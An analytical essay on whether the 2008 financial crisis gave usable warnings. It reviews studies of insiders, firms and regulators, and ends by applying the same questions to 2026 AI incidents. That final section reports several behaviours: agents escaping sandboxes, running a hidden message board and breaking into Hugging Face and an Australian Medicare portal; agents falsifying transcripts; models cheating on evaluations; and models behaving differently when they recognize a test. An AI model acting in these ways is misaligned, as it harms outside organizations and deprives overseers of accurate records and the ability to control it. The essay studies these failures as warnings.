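His count is good evidence that the public had little warning, though a single recommendation to sell would be more informative if we knew how often analysts recommended selling any large bank. It is weaker evidence that officials had little warning, because the analysts had not seen the liquidity tests that Lehman failed, and Repo 105 had made the accounts they relied on look stronger. The price of default insurance was low partly because the Federal Reserve was lending to investment banks.

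The millionaire test is also too strict. A supervisor who thought in June 2008 that Lehman had a 1 in 5 chance of failing within six months would have had ample reason to prepare for a bankruptcy, even while thinking that a bet on it would probably lose.

### Hindsight and habitual pessimists

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. It also affects which warnings we remember. Rajan's speech is famous because much of it came true. Many prominent warnings of the same period were about a different crisis. The United States was borrowing heavily from abroad, and some economists feared that foreign lenders would become unwilling to keep lending, the dollar would collapse and interest rates would soar. Instead, the dollar rose in the autumn of 2008 because frightened investors wanted American government debt.

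An official in 2005 had to choose among these warnings without knowing which would prove right. If the dollar had collapsed and house prices had levelled off, historians might now ask why nobody listened to the economists who warned about foreign borrowing.

Forecasters who are always gloomy add to the difficulty. A prediction is informative only if the forecaster is more likely to make it before a crisis than at other times. Suppose 7 per cent of three-year periods contain a crisis. One forecaster warns before 90 per cent of crises, but also in 60 per cent of calm periods. When he warns, the chance of a crisis rises only to about 10 per cent:

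(0.07 × 0.9) / (0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × 0.6) ≈ 0.10

A second forecaster predicts only half of all crises but warns in just 5 per cent of calm periods. Her warning raises the chance of a crisis to about 43 per cent. After a crisis, the first forecaster is more likely to have predicted it, but the second would have been far more useful beforehand. A listener needs a record of their false alarms to tell them apart, and few people keep one.

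### The Commission's verdict and the two dissents

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority rejected the claim that nobody could have known. It blamed "human action and inaction" and pointed to the growth of subprime lending, unsustainable house prices, reports of predatory lending, rising household debt, and rapid growth in derivatives and repo. Rooney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* reports that the Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and held 19 days of hearings. But only the six members chosen by Democrats endorsed the report, and all four chosen by Republicans dissented.

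The majority also conceded part of the sceptics' case. It found that senior officials knew about the debate over a housing bubble but did not realize that the bubble's collapse could threaten the whole financial system. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed, Christopher Cox of the SEC said he was comfortable with the investment banks' capital. A month before Lehman failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman's derivatives. These officials could have asked earlier, which supports the majority's view that the crisis was avoidable, but they do not seem to have ignored a danger they understood.

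The majority's list of warning signs leaves out the times when the same signs appeared and no crisis followed, much as a study of failed banks alone leaves out the banks that survived.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, disputed the majority's claim that stricter American regulation would have prevented the crisis. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and some of them relied little on American-style securitization. Large financial firms failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland and Spain, many of them under stricter rules than those in the United States. The three dissenters therefore gave more weight to a worldwide credit boom, which they traced largely to savings from China, other developing countries and oil producers. They named ten essential causes and criticized the majority for listing everything that had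 gone wrong.

The comparison with other countries is a strong objection to blaming Greenspan or the SEC alone, but a weaker argument that the crisis was unavoidable. Thomas later told Congress that each of the ten causes was necessary and that together they were sufficient. One of the ten was that large firms held too little capital and depended on overnight loans. If that cause was necessary, making those firms safer would have prevented the crisis, even with foreign money pouring in and house prices rising.

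Wallison, the fourth dissenter, also thought the crisis was avoidable, but he blamed American housing policy. He said it had produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all mortgages in the country. HousingWire's *Wallison singles out US housing policy causing financial crisis* quotes his conclusion that without this policy the crisis "would never have occurred".

Wallison's figure came from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer at Fannie Mae. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Pinto's total is far above every other estimate, and cites a GAO figure of 4.59 million high-risk loans. A sixfold gap must reflect different definitions of risk. American housing policy also cannot easily explain a housing bubble in Spain, which is a problem for Wallison's argument.

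### How often booms have ended in crises

Unlike the Commission's list, the count by Greenwood and colleagues includes false alarms. They studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They counted a crisis as beginning when there was a banking panic, or when bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent and many banks failed.

They defined a "red zone" for households and another for businesses. A country was in the household red zone if, over three years, growth in household debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of the whole sample and growth in real house prices was in the top third. This meant debt had risen by more than 7.6 percentage points of GDP and real house prices by more than about 13.5 per cent. The business red zone used business debt and share prices.

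The chance of a crisis within three years was about 40 per cent in a red zone, compared with about 7 per cent when neither credit nor prices were growing unusually fast. Credit growth by itself was a much weaker signal. The table shows how the results varied by signal.

| Signal | Signals followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a signal in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| Household red zone | 37% (42 of 114) | 48% (21 of 44) |
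| Business red zone | 45% (34 of 75) | 40% (20 of 50) |
| Either red zone | 36% (61 of 170) | 64% (32 of 50) |
| Both red zones at once | 79% (15 of 19) | 16% (7 of 44) |
| Either zone, with looser limits | 20% (103 of 515) | 82% (41 of 50) |

No row is good in both columns. An official who waited for both red zones at once would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss five crises out of six. With the looser limits, the official would catch most crises but be wrong four times out of five.

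Hindsight could have biased this study too, since it appeared long after 2008 and used the whole sample to define fast growth. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results when they set the limits using only the data available at each date, and when they separately ended the analysis before the 2008 crisis. Borio and Lowe had identified the same combination of variables in 2002, so that choice was not a product of hindsight either. But many of the crises began together in 2007 and 2008, and red zones often lasted several years, so the counts overstate the number of independent tests.

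The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues, who also took account of booms in other countries, put its chance of a crisis within three years at 31 per cent in 2002 and 51 per cent in 2006. A usable warning therefore existed, at least in the sense that officials could have calculated something like these figures from published data. It could not have shown when the crisis would begin, which banks would fail, or how they would fail. The crisis began in 2007, so by the study's own scoring the signals of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms.

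This largely reconciles the study with the evidence of expert disagreement. Economists could not predict the path of house prices, but supervisors needed only a rough probability of a crisis to decide how much capital banks should hold, and the history of credit booms could provide one. Samuel Hanson, who co-wrote the study, made a similar point in October 2026 about the borrowing behind the AI investment boom. He told a reporter that the lights were "flashing orange" and compared the economy to a dry forest. In his view, asking whether a crisis is imminent is the wrong way to think about managing risk.

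### When a warning justifies action

The value of a preventive measure depends on the probability of a crisis (*p*), what the crisis would cost (*C*), and the share of that probability the measure removes (*r*). Multiplying the three gives the expected saving:

value = *p* × *C* × *r*

If, for illustration, a crisis costs 10 per cent of a year's output and a preventive measure cuts its probability by a quarter, the measure is worth 0.40 × 10 × 0.25, or 1 per cent of output, when that probability is 40 per cent. At 7 per cent it is worth 0.175 per cent. A measure that costs half a per cent of output is therefore worth taking in the red zone but not in normal times, and it breaks even when the probability of a crisis is 20 per cent.

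The assumed cost of a crisis may be far too low. Greenwood and colleagues use 150 per cent of a year's output, because countries often never return to their earlier growth path. With that figure and the same assumed effect, the measure is worth 15 per cent of output in the red zone and about 2.6 per cent in normal times. If crises cost that much, many precautions are worth taking permanently, with or without a warning.

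Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that there are no rigorous estimates of the measure's effect. As an example, they consider an action that would reduce the severity of a crisis by 30 per cent but lower GDP by 1 per cent for two years if the alarm was false. In their model, the best policy would catch 68 per cent of crises, but only about 31 per cent of its alarms would be followed by a crisis. Doing nothing would make sense only if the same action reduced the severity by about 2 per cent or less.

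They also found that output grew fairly normally after false alarms, which they take as a hint that false alarms do little harm. This evidence is weak because it shows what happens when a boom ends without a crisis, not how much harm it does to restrain one. That harm also depends on which measure is used and when. Raising interest rates in 2002, soon after a recession, would have put more people out of work than requiring larger down payments or more bank capital.

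Even a justified measure will usually look like a mistake. Suppose officials respond to 100 red-zone alarms with the measure that costs half a per cent of output. In 60 cases there would have been no crisis anyway. In 30 the crisis happens despite the measure, and in 10 the measure prevents it. Using the lower figure for the cost of a crisis, those 10 successes save twice what all 100 attempts cost. But nobody can tell those 10 from the 60 false alarms, so the officials get blamed for 30 crises and for slowing the economy in 70 cases where nothing seemed wrong.

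## Whether insiders knew, and whether anyone could have acted

The four explanations differ on whether people in the mortgage business expected a crash and whether anyone who saw the danger could have done something about it. Insiders' own home purchases are better evidence of what they expected than their work emails and research reports, which their jobs gave them reasons to slant.

### What securitization managers did with their own homes

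*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied 400 people who worked with mortgage securities, drawn from the 1,760 who registered for the American Securitization Forum's early 2006 conference in Las Vegas, the industry's largest. They came from 176 firms and were mostly vice presidents, senior vice presidents and managing directors. The sample was deliberately tilted towards firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman, Citigroup and Countrywide.

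Cheng and his co-authors compared the managers with two other groups. The first was 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The second was 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law, matched to the managers by age and place of work. Public records of deeds and property taxes showed which homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

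A manager who expected a crash had good reason to sell his home, but he might have kept it because moving is expensive and few people can time a crash. He should at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive house. The managers' purchases cost $762,000 on average, so a buyer who put down 20 per cent, or about $152,000, would have lost all of it if prices fell by 20 per cent.

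| Transactions per 100 homeowners | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sold a home without replacing it** | | | |
| Securitization managers | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Equity analysts | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Lawyers | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| **Bought a second or more expensive home** | | | |
| Securitization managers | 9.7 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Equity analysts | 8.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers | 5.4 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

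The managers did not sell ahead of the crash or hold back from buying. In 2005 they made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts did, after adjusting for age and for how many people already had several homes, and that gap is too large to put down to chance. The gaps in 2004 and 2006, and the 2005 gap with the lawyers, could be due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's returns on housing with what that person would have earned by simply keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. By the end of 2010, buying and selling had lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for each of the other groups. After similar adjustments, the managers did significantly worse than the analysts, but not significantly worse than the lawyers.

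Managers on the side that sold mortgage securities lost 7.2 points through their own home transactions, while those on the buying side lost only 1.6. This doesn't fit the popular account of the crisis, in which the sellers knew something that the buyers did not.

An early draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) found no significant difference in returns between the managers and either comparison group from 2004 to 2010. It is therefore safer to conclude that the managers did no better than other people, rather than that they did worse. Doing no better is enough to suggest that they did not foresee the crash.

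### How much the home purchases prove

These managers did not run their firms, but they were closer to the loans than any chief executive, and most of the damning emails that lawsuits revealed came from people who dealt in CDOs rather than from senior executives. Most of the chief executives kept their bank shares through the collapse, which suggests that they did not expect it either.

An average can also hide a well-informed minority. Suppose 300 of the managers owned homes in 2005, a tenth of them foresaw the crash and bought nothing, and the rest bought at the analysts' rate of 7 per 100. The whole group would have made about 19 purchases instead of 21, a difference too small to detect in a sample of this size. Anyone who had already left the business because he expected a crash was probably not at the conference. So the study rules out widespread foreknowledge, but it could have missed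 a few dozen people who knew.

The managers may have bought houses to live in, simply because they were richer. Their average income at the time of purchase, as recorded on mortgage applications, rose by 37 per cent between 2000 to 2003 and 2004 to 2006, compared with 16 per cent for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues answer that a manager who saw a crash coming would also have expected his bonuses to stop, and so would have spent less relative to his income. Instead the average purchase rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, though the income figures are rough and probably leave out some forms of pay. Many managers then sold those homes in 2007 and 2008, often after losing their jobs, which suggests they had counted on the income lasting.

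The managers also did not push the risk onto their lenders. Like the other groups, they typically borrowed about 80 per cent of the price. They might have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as by betting against the shares of homebuilders, although that would have been an imprecise hedge against a fall in the price of a house.

The more serious limitation is that a person can know that loans are bad without expecting house prices to fall. One of Richard Bowen's colleagues at Citigroup could have believed all his warnings about defective mortgages and still bought a second home in Connecticut. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013), a later version of the study, accepts this and argues that if Wall Street helped to loosen subprime lending, it did so without expecting a wider crash in housing.

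The managers could also have taken the risk of a crash seriously and still bought homes. Lehman's analysts assigned probabilities to five house-price scenarios in August 2005, and the weighted average was an initial rise of about 5 per cent a year. Someone who believed those numbers had little reason to put off buying a house. But a 1 in 20 chance of a meltdown should worry a bank with 30 dollars of assets for each dollar of capital far more than it worries a family with a steady income. We can therefore infer from the home purchases that few managers thought a crash likely, but much less about whether they knew of a small chance of one. Knowing of that small chance was reason enough for a bank to hold fewer mortgage assets.

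Many insiders knew that the loans were poor, but few seem to have expected house prices to fall across the country. This is evidence against the version of the incentive theory in which bankers foresaw the crash and profited from it. It is only weak evidence against the version in which pay discouraged people from asking what would happen if prices fell, and Cheng and colleagues note that badly designed incentives can themselves distort beliefs.

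It is less clear whether better-placed people could have seen the crash coming. In their 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues also looked at real estate lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not trade in it. The lawyers bought less aggressively than the securitization managers and did significantly better, which the researchers took as evidence against the idea that the crash was bad luck. The published article omits this comparison and leaves open the possibility that nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, so the draft's result is tentative.

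### Firms that cut their exposure

Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a firm that acted. In December 2006 its mortgage desk lost money for about ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but on 14 December the chief financial officer, David Viniar, met with traders and risk managers, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to subprime mortgages. Over the following weeks the traders sold securities and bought protection against default, and early in 2007 Goldman was positioned to gain if subprime securities fell. HSBC and New Century did not report their troubles until 7 February, nearly eight weeks after the meeting.

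A run of daily losses prompted Goldman's decision, and nobody at the meeting had to prove that house prices would fall nationwide. Goldman could react to the losses because it valued its positions at market prices every day. A bank that carried the same securities at face value would have recorded no losses to discuss.

However, Goldman kept selling mortgage products. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, it created and sold about $25 billion of CDOs between December 2006 and August 2007. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle SEC charges over one of them, and acknowledged that its marketing material had left out information investors should have had. Goldman was able to act on the warning, but it did so for its own benefit, and some of the risk it shed ended up with its customers.

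Other firms could not all have followed, because every seller needs a buyer. If the large banks had all tried to sell their holdings in December 2006, prices would have dropped immediately. But they could all have stopped buying new loans, and lenders went on to make about $190 billion of subprime loans in 2007. An earlier fall in prices would have hurt, but fewer bad loans would have been outstanding.

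#### The regulators' comparison of eleven firms

The Senior Supervisors Group consisted of seven regulators from five countries, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC. It sent a questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and interviewed their senior managers in November 2007. Its report, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), found that some firms had seen the growing danger and cut back, some had seen it and accepted it, and others had not fully seen it in time.

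This variety makes a single explanation hard to defend. Bad models can explain why some firms missed the risk, but profit or competition better explains why others saw it and kept it. The firms that cut back are evidence against the claim that no usable warning existed. Some of them had identified the main sources of risk by the middle of 2006, which gave them as much as a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still affordable.

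The firms that did better distrusted the agencies' ratings and had their own staff assess the loans underlying complex securities. After the trouble began, they were also more likely to check their valuations by selling a small part of a holding. Suppose a bank values a CDO tranche at its face value of $1 billion, sells $10 million of it and receives $9.2 million. The rest is probably also worth about 92 cents on the dollar, so the bank should admit a loss of roughly $80 million on the whole position. The test costs little, but a manager who doesn't want to know the answer can easily avoid it.

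They also charged each business unit for the emergency cash it might one day need. If a bank earns $20 million a year from guaranteeing an investment vehicle, and its treasury charges $25 million for holding enough cash to back the guarantee, the guarantee no longer looks profitable. Some firms avoided structured investment vehicles, or storing loans for CDOs, because the possible drain on cash outweighed the return.

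At the firms with larger losses, managers continued to value the safest CDO tranches at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated. Some assumed that these tranches would be as steady as top-rated corporate bonds. Senior managers had often been under pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading market position, and some firms kept adding exposure until the summer of 2007.

The Senior Supervisors Group warned in its covering letter that it had relied mainly on discussions with the firms and had finished its work before the turmoil was over. The letter is dated 6 March 2008, about a week before Bear Stearns lost its funding. The group did not name the firms or publish their answers. Managers whose firms had fared well up to late 2007 had a strong incentive to credit their own foresight, and some may only have been lucky.

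The Senior Supervisors Group's next report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), focused on firms that depended too heavily on uninterrupted funding. A bank could have this weakness even after cutting back on mortgages. Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008, which brought it under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and took $10 billion of government capital the following month.

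#### Whether strong risk officers helped

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, avoided some of the hindsight in those interviews by scoring banks from annual reports and regulatory filings. They covered 72 listed American companies that own banks, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Their index combines six measures of the people who were supposed to control risk:

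- whether the company had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

Tail risk here is the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. A bank whose index in 2005 and 2006 was one standard deviation higher had about 11 per cent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had fewer bad loans and better profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index went with 5 to 13 per cent less tail risk the following year. The average loss on a bad day was 4.7 per cent, so a stronger risk function would have reduced it to between 4.1 and 4.4 per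 cent. That difference is real but small compared with the fall in bank shares in 2008.

The risk officers may not account for all of this either. Cautious banks may both take less risk and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that had suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks. But further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. Banks with a higher index also appeared to own fewer private mortgage securities, but that finding was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size.

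An index like this records a risk officer's rank and pay, but not what happens when the officer objects to a deal. Lehman had a chief risk officer, and its leaders overruled her. Lehman is not in the sample because it was not a bank holding company.

### What regulators could have done

Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1997 to 2005, worried about subprime lending years before the crisis. Around 2000 he suggested to Alan Greenspan that the Federal Reserve send examiners into the consumer lending companies that banking groups owned. The Federal Reserve supervised the groups but did not routinely examine these companies for abusive lending. Greenspan opposed the idea because he thought examining so many lenders would be difficult, might reduce credit for poorer borrowers, and could let dishonest lenders use a Federal Reserve inspection as a seal of approval. Gramlich did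 not take the proposal to the full board.

He was concerned about the treatment of borrowers, not a run on the banks. This weakens the argument that officials had no usable warning. They had reason to examine lenders without forecasting a financial crisis, because people were already losing their homes to loans they could not afford.

The proposal would have covered only part of the market. Examiners could have visited HSBC's American lending business, which belonged to a banking group, but not New Century, which was independent. In 2007, Gramlich compared the market to a city with a law against murder but no police on the beat, saying that more than half of subprime loans came from independent lenders with no federal supervisor.

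The Federal Reserve did have one power over every mortgage lender. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 allowed it to ban unfair or deceptive mortgage practices. In 2001 it tightened the rules for the most expensive loans, and its economists expected the rules to cover 38 per cent of subprime loans, up from 12 per cent. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay just below the limits, and the Commission found that the rules ended up covering about 1 per cent. The Federal Reserve knew this by late 2005 but did not issue a broader rule.

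Instead it worked with the other federal bank regulators on guidance for "non-traditional" mortgages, such as those that were interest-only at first. When they proposed it in December 2005, banks and their trade associations objected that it exaggerated the risks. The regulators did not issue the final version until the autumn of 2006, after the Case-Shiller index had peaked. They told lenders to check that borrowers could afford the full payments that would come later. But guidance is weaker than a rule, and independent lenders had to follow it only where a state adopted something similar. It also did not directly address the standard variable-rate subprime loan. The regulators issued a statement on those loans in June 2007, after dozens of the lenders had failed.

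In July 2008 the Federal Reserve finally used the 1994 law to write rules for all lenders. Anyone making a high-priced mortgage had to verify the borrower's income and ability to repay, and could no longer rely on the value of the house. Most of the rules took effect in October 2009, when there was hardly any subprime lending left.

The Commission's majority said that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. This is hard to dispute for mortgage standards, because Congress passed no new law between Gramlich's proposal and the Federal Reserve's 2008 rules. Bernanke told the Commission that not dealing with mortgage abuses was the Federal Reserve's most severe failure in the crisis.

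Regulators have a better defence on enforcement and politics. The Federal Reserve could write a rule for New Century, but the Federal Trade Commission and the states, which had few examiners, would have had to enforce it. Both political parties wanted more people to own homes. A strict rule in 2004 would also have turned away many borrowers who would have kept up their payments. If three in ten would have defaulted, a ban on lending to the whole group would have denied loans to seven families who would have repaid for every three it protected, and the families turned away would have complained to Congress.

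These are good reasons to expect opposition, but they do not show that the attempt would have been useless. Lenders made about $1.4 trillion of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007. A rule in force from the start of 2005 that prevented a third of them would have avoided about $100 billion of losses, assuming those loans would have lost the 22 per cent that JPMorgan later expected on deals from the second half of 2005. The rule would probably also have made the boom smaller. William Poole's argument that only action in 2004 to 2006 could have changed the outcome therefore also implies that officials could have done something worthwhile at the time.

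### The four views compared

The views overlap in practice, since a bonus can make a bad model more attractive and a few good years can make both the bonus and the model seem sensible. But the views predict different things about who should have known, who should have acted and what records those people should have left.

| View | What it predicts | What researchers and investigators found | Evidence that would help decide |
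|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and competition kept people from acting | Insiders see the danger, keep selling and protect their own money | Raised CDO ratings mostly helped the issuers who paid for them, and Goldman cut its own exposure while selling CDOs. But securitization managers kept buying homes, and those who sold mortgage securities did worst | Complete personal finances of traders and loan buyers, including hedges, set beside their bonuses and the warnings they had received |
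| Sincere people trusted wrong models | Insiders treat housing as safe with their own money, and firms that use other methods behave differently | The home purchases fit, as do the better results of firms that made their own valuations. But some firms recognized the risk and accepted it | Private forecasts written before 2007, by people with and without a stake in the answer |
| Warning signs came to seem normal | Limits loosen openly in small steps, and objections fade | Lehman's stress tests fit. The large increase in its main limit, made over its risk officer's objections, does not | Records of limits, breaches and exceptions at banks that survived |
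| No usable warning existed | Firms with similar information do well or badly by luck, and regulators have no sound basis for acting | Economists disagreed about house prices. But some large firms cut back from mid-2006, and the Federal Reserve had held the power to set lending rules since 1994 | Dated decisions to cut exposure at all large firms, including cuts in earlier years that proved unnecessary |

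## What AI developers have seen in their own systems and how they responded

Judging whether bankers ignored warnings requires dated records of what they noticed, whom they told and what they decided. Some similar records already exist for AI developers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, published accounts of their own models breaking into other organizations' computers. The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves after the events, so the accounts are more reliable about dates than about motives.

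The cases involve agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations of what it can do and how it behaves. Cyber evaluations measure its skill at hacking. For these, developers usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents away from real systems.

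### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble inside OpenAI to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal service. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended. At about that time an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed the forbidden internet access.

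According to OpenAI's technical report, the next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. The next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and tightened access, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

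OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their colleagues had identified it eight days earlier, so OpenAI had a usable warning, but it had not reached the people who decided to restart the evaluations. The published accounts do not explain the advice of 27 June. The staff on call may have thought the activity harmless, trusted the sandbox to hold, or doubted that they had the authority to stop the run.

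Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a new investigation, which connected the two events a day later. OpenAI told Hugging Face immediately and made its involvement public on 21 July. It disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened, but that was 55 days after agents first reached the internet.

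Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have helped. They read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident.

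The evaluation was also risky. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means went on to try others.

#### The outside review

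METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, whereas OpenAI's summary stresses that they were looking for solutions to copy. Many already had the right answers but reasoned that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

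METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but investigators rely on these transcripts to reconstruct what happened. Some agents declined to take part in the attack, which makes it harder to generalise about what the models were inclined to do.

The review mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It did not examine the earlier signs in training or OpenAI's investigation and remedies. Independent evidence therefore exists for what the agents did, but the account of who noticed what in May and June comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text discloses. METR admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands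 by its conclusions.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and found signs of trouble that day. Anthropic immediately stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. It notified the organizations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them, and published its account on 30 July.

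An outside firm had built the evaluations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the firm's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the firm had noticed the breaches, nor had the two victims Anthropic managed to reach. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, these breaches might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the following weeks. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). It thought Claude had mostly mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two alignment problems to this explanation: the models might have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue,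 and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

For a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from several points in the original record, with stronger evidence that its targets were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had rushed its first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since the victims needed to know about the breach before anyone could establish why it had happened.

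The first search had also missed an incident from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for a planned METR review. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Its audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe, possibly because such behaviour is rare. The July search covered 141,006 runs and found six that led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried the same risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of producing at least one breach.

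But the risk depended heavily on the situation. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A few dozen runs of the right test would have revealed the problem, but Anthropic had never tried a cyber evaluation that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

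### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. The site refused some of its requests, and the agent got around the restriction, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It opened some non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it saw patients' records.

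OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. On 10 September, it notified the agency responsible, Services Australia, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. That was 84 days after the breach and 30 days after OpenAI found it. Anthropic had taken three days to tell its victims, and OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

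OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, because a false report would have wasted the government's time. But OpenAI could have warned the agency in August that it was still investigating, as it had warned Hugging Face when the connection was only probable. OpenAI promised faster escalation in its reports on the Hugging Face attack, which it published in the middle of the 30 days.

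The Australian government was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's systems had not detected the breach. Services Australia took five days to pass OpenAI's email to the national cyber security agency, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found evidence in government emails and texts of further delays. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 23 September, and his government set up a task force that will also consider whether OpenAI broke the law. A week before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of agents misbehaving.

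### Evaluations that reveal less

Developers look for dangerous abilities and habits mainly through testing, so a test that stops working is itself a warning sign. A test can fail because the model recognizes it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. In one experimental run, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

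Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 9.8 per cent. If it recognizes 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent. Errors of that size are tolerable, but Apollo and OpenAI could count only the cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If it recognized nine tests in ten, the measured rate would be 1 per cent.

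Models can also cheat on tests. METR measures a model's ability by its "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

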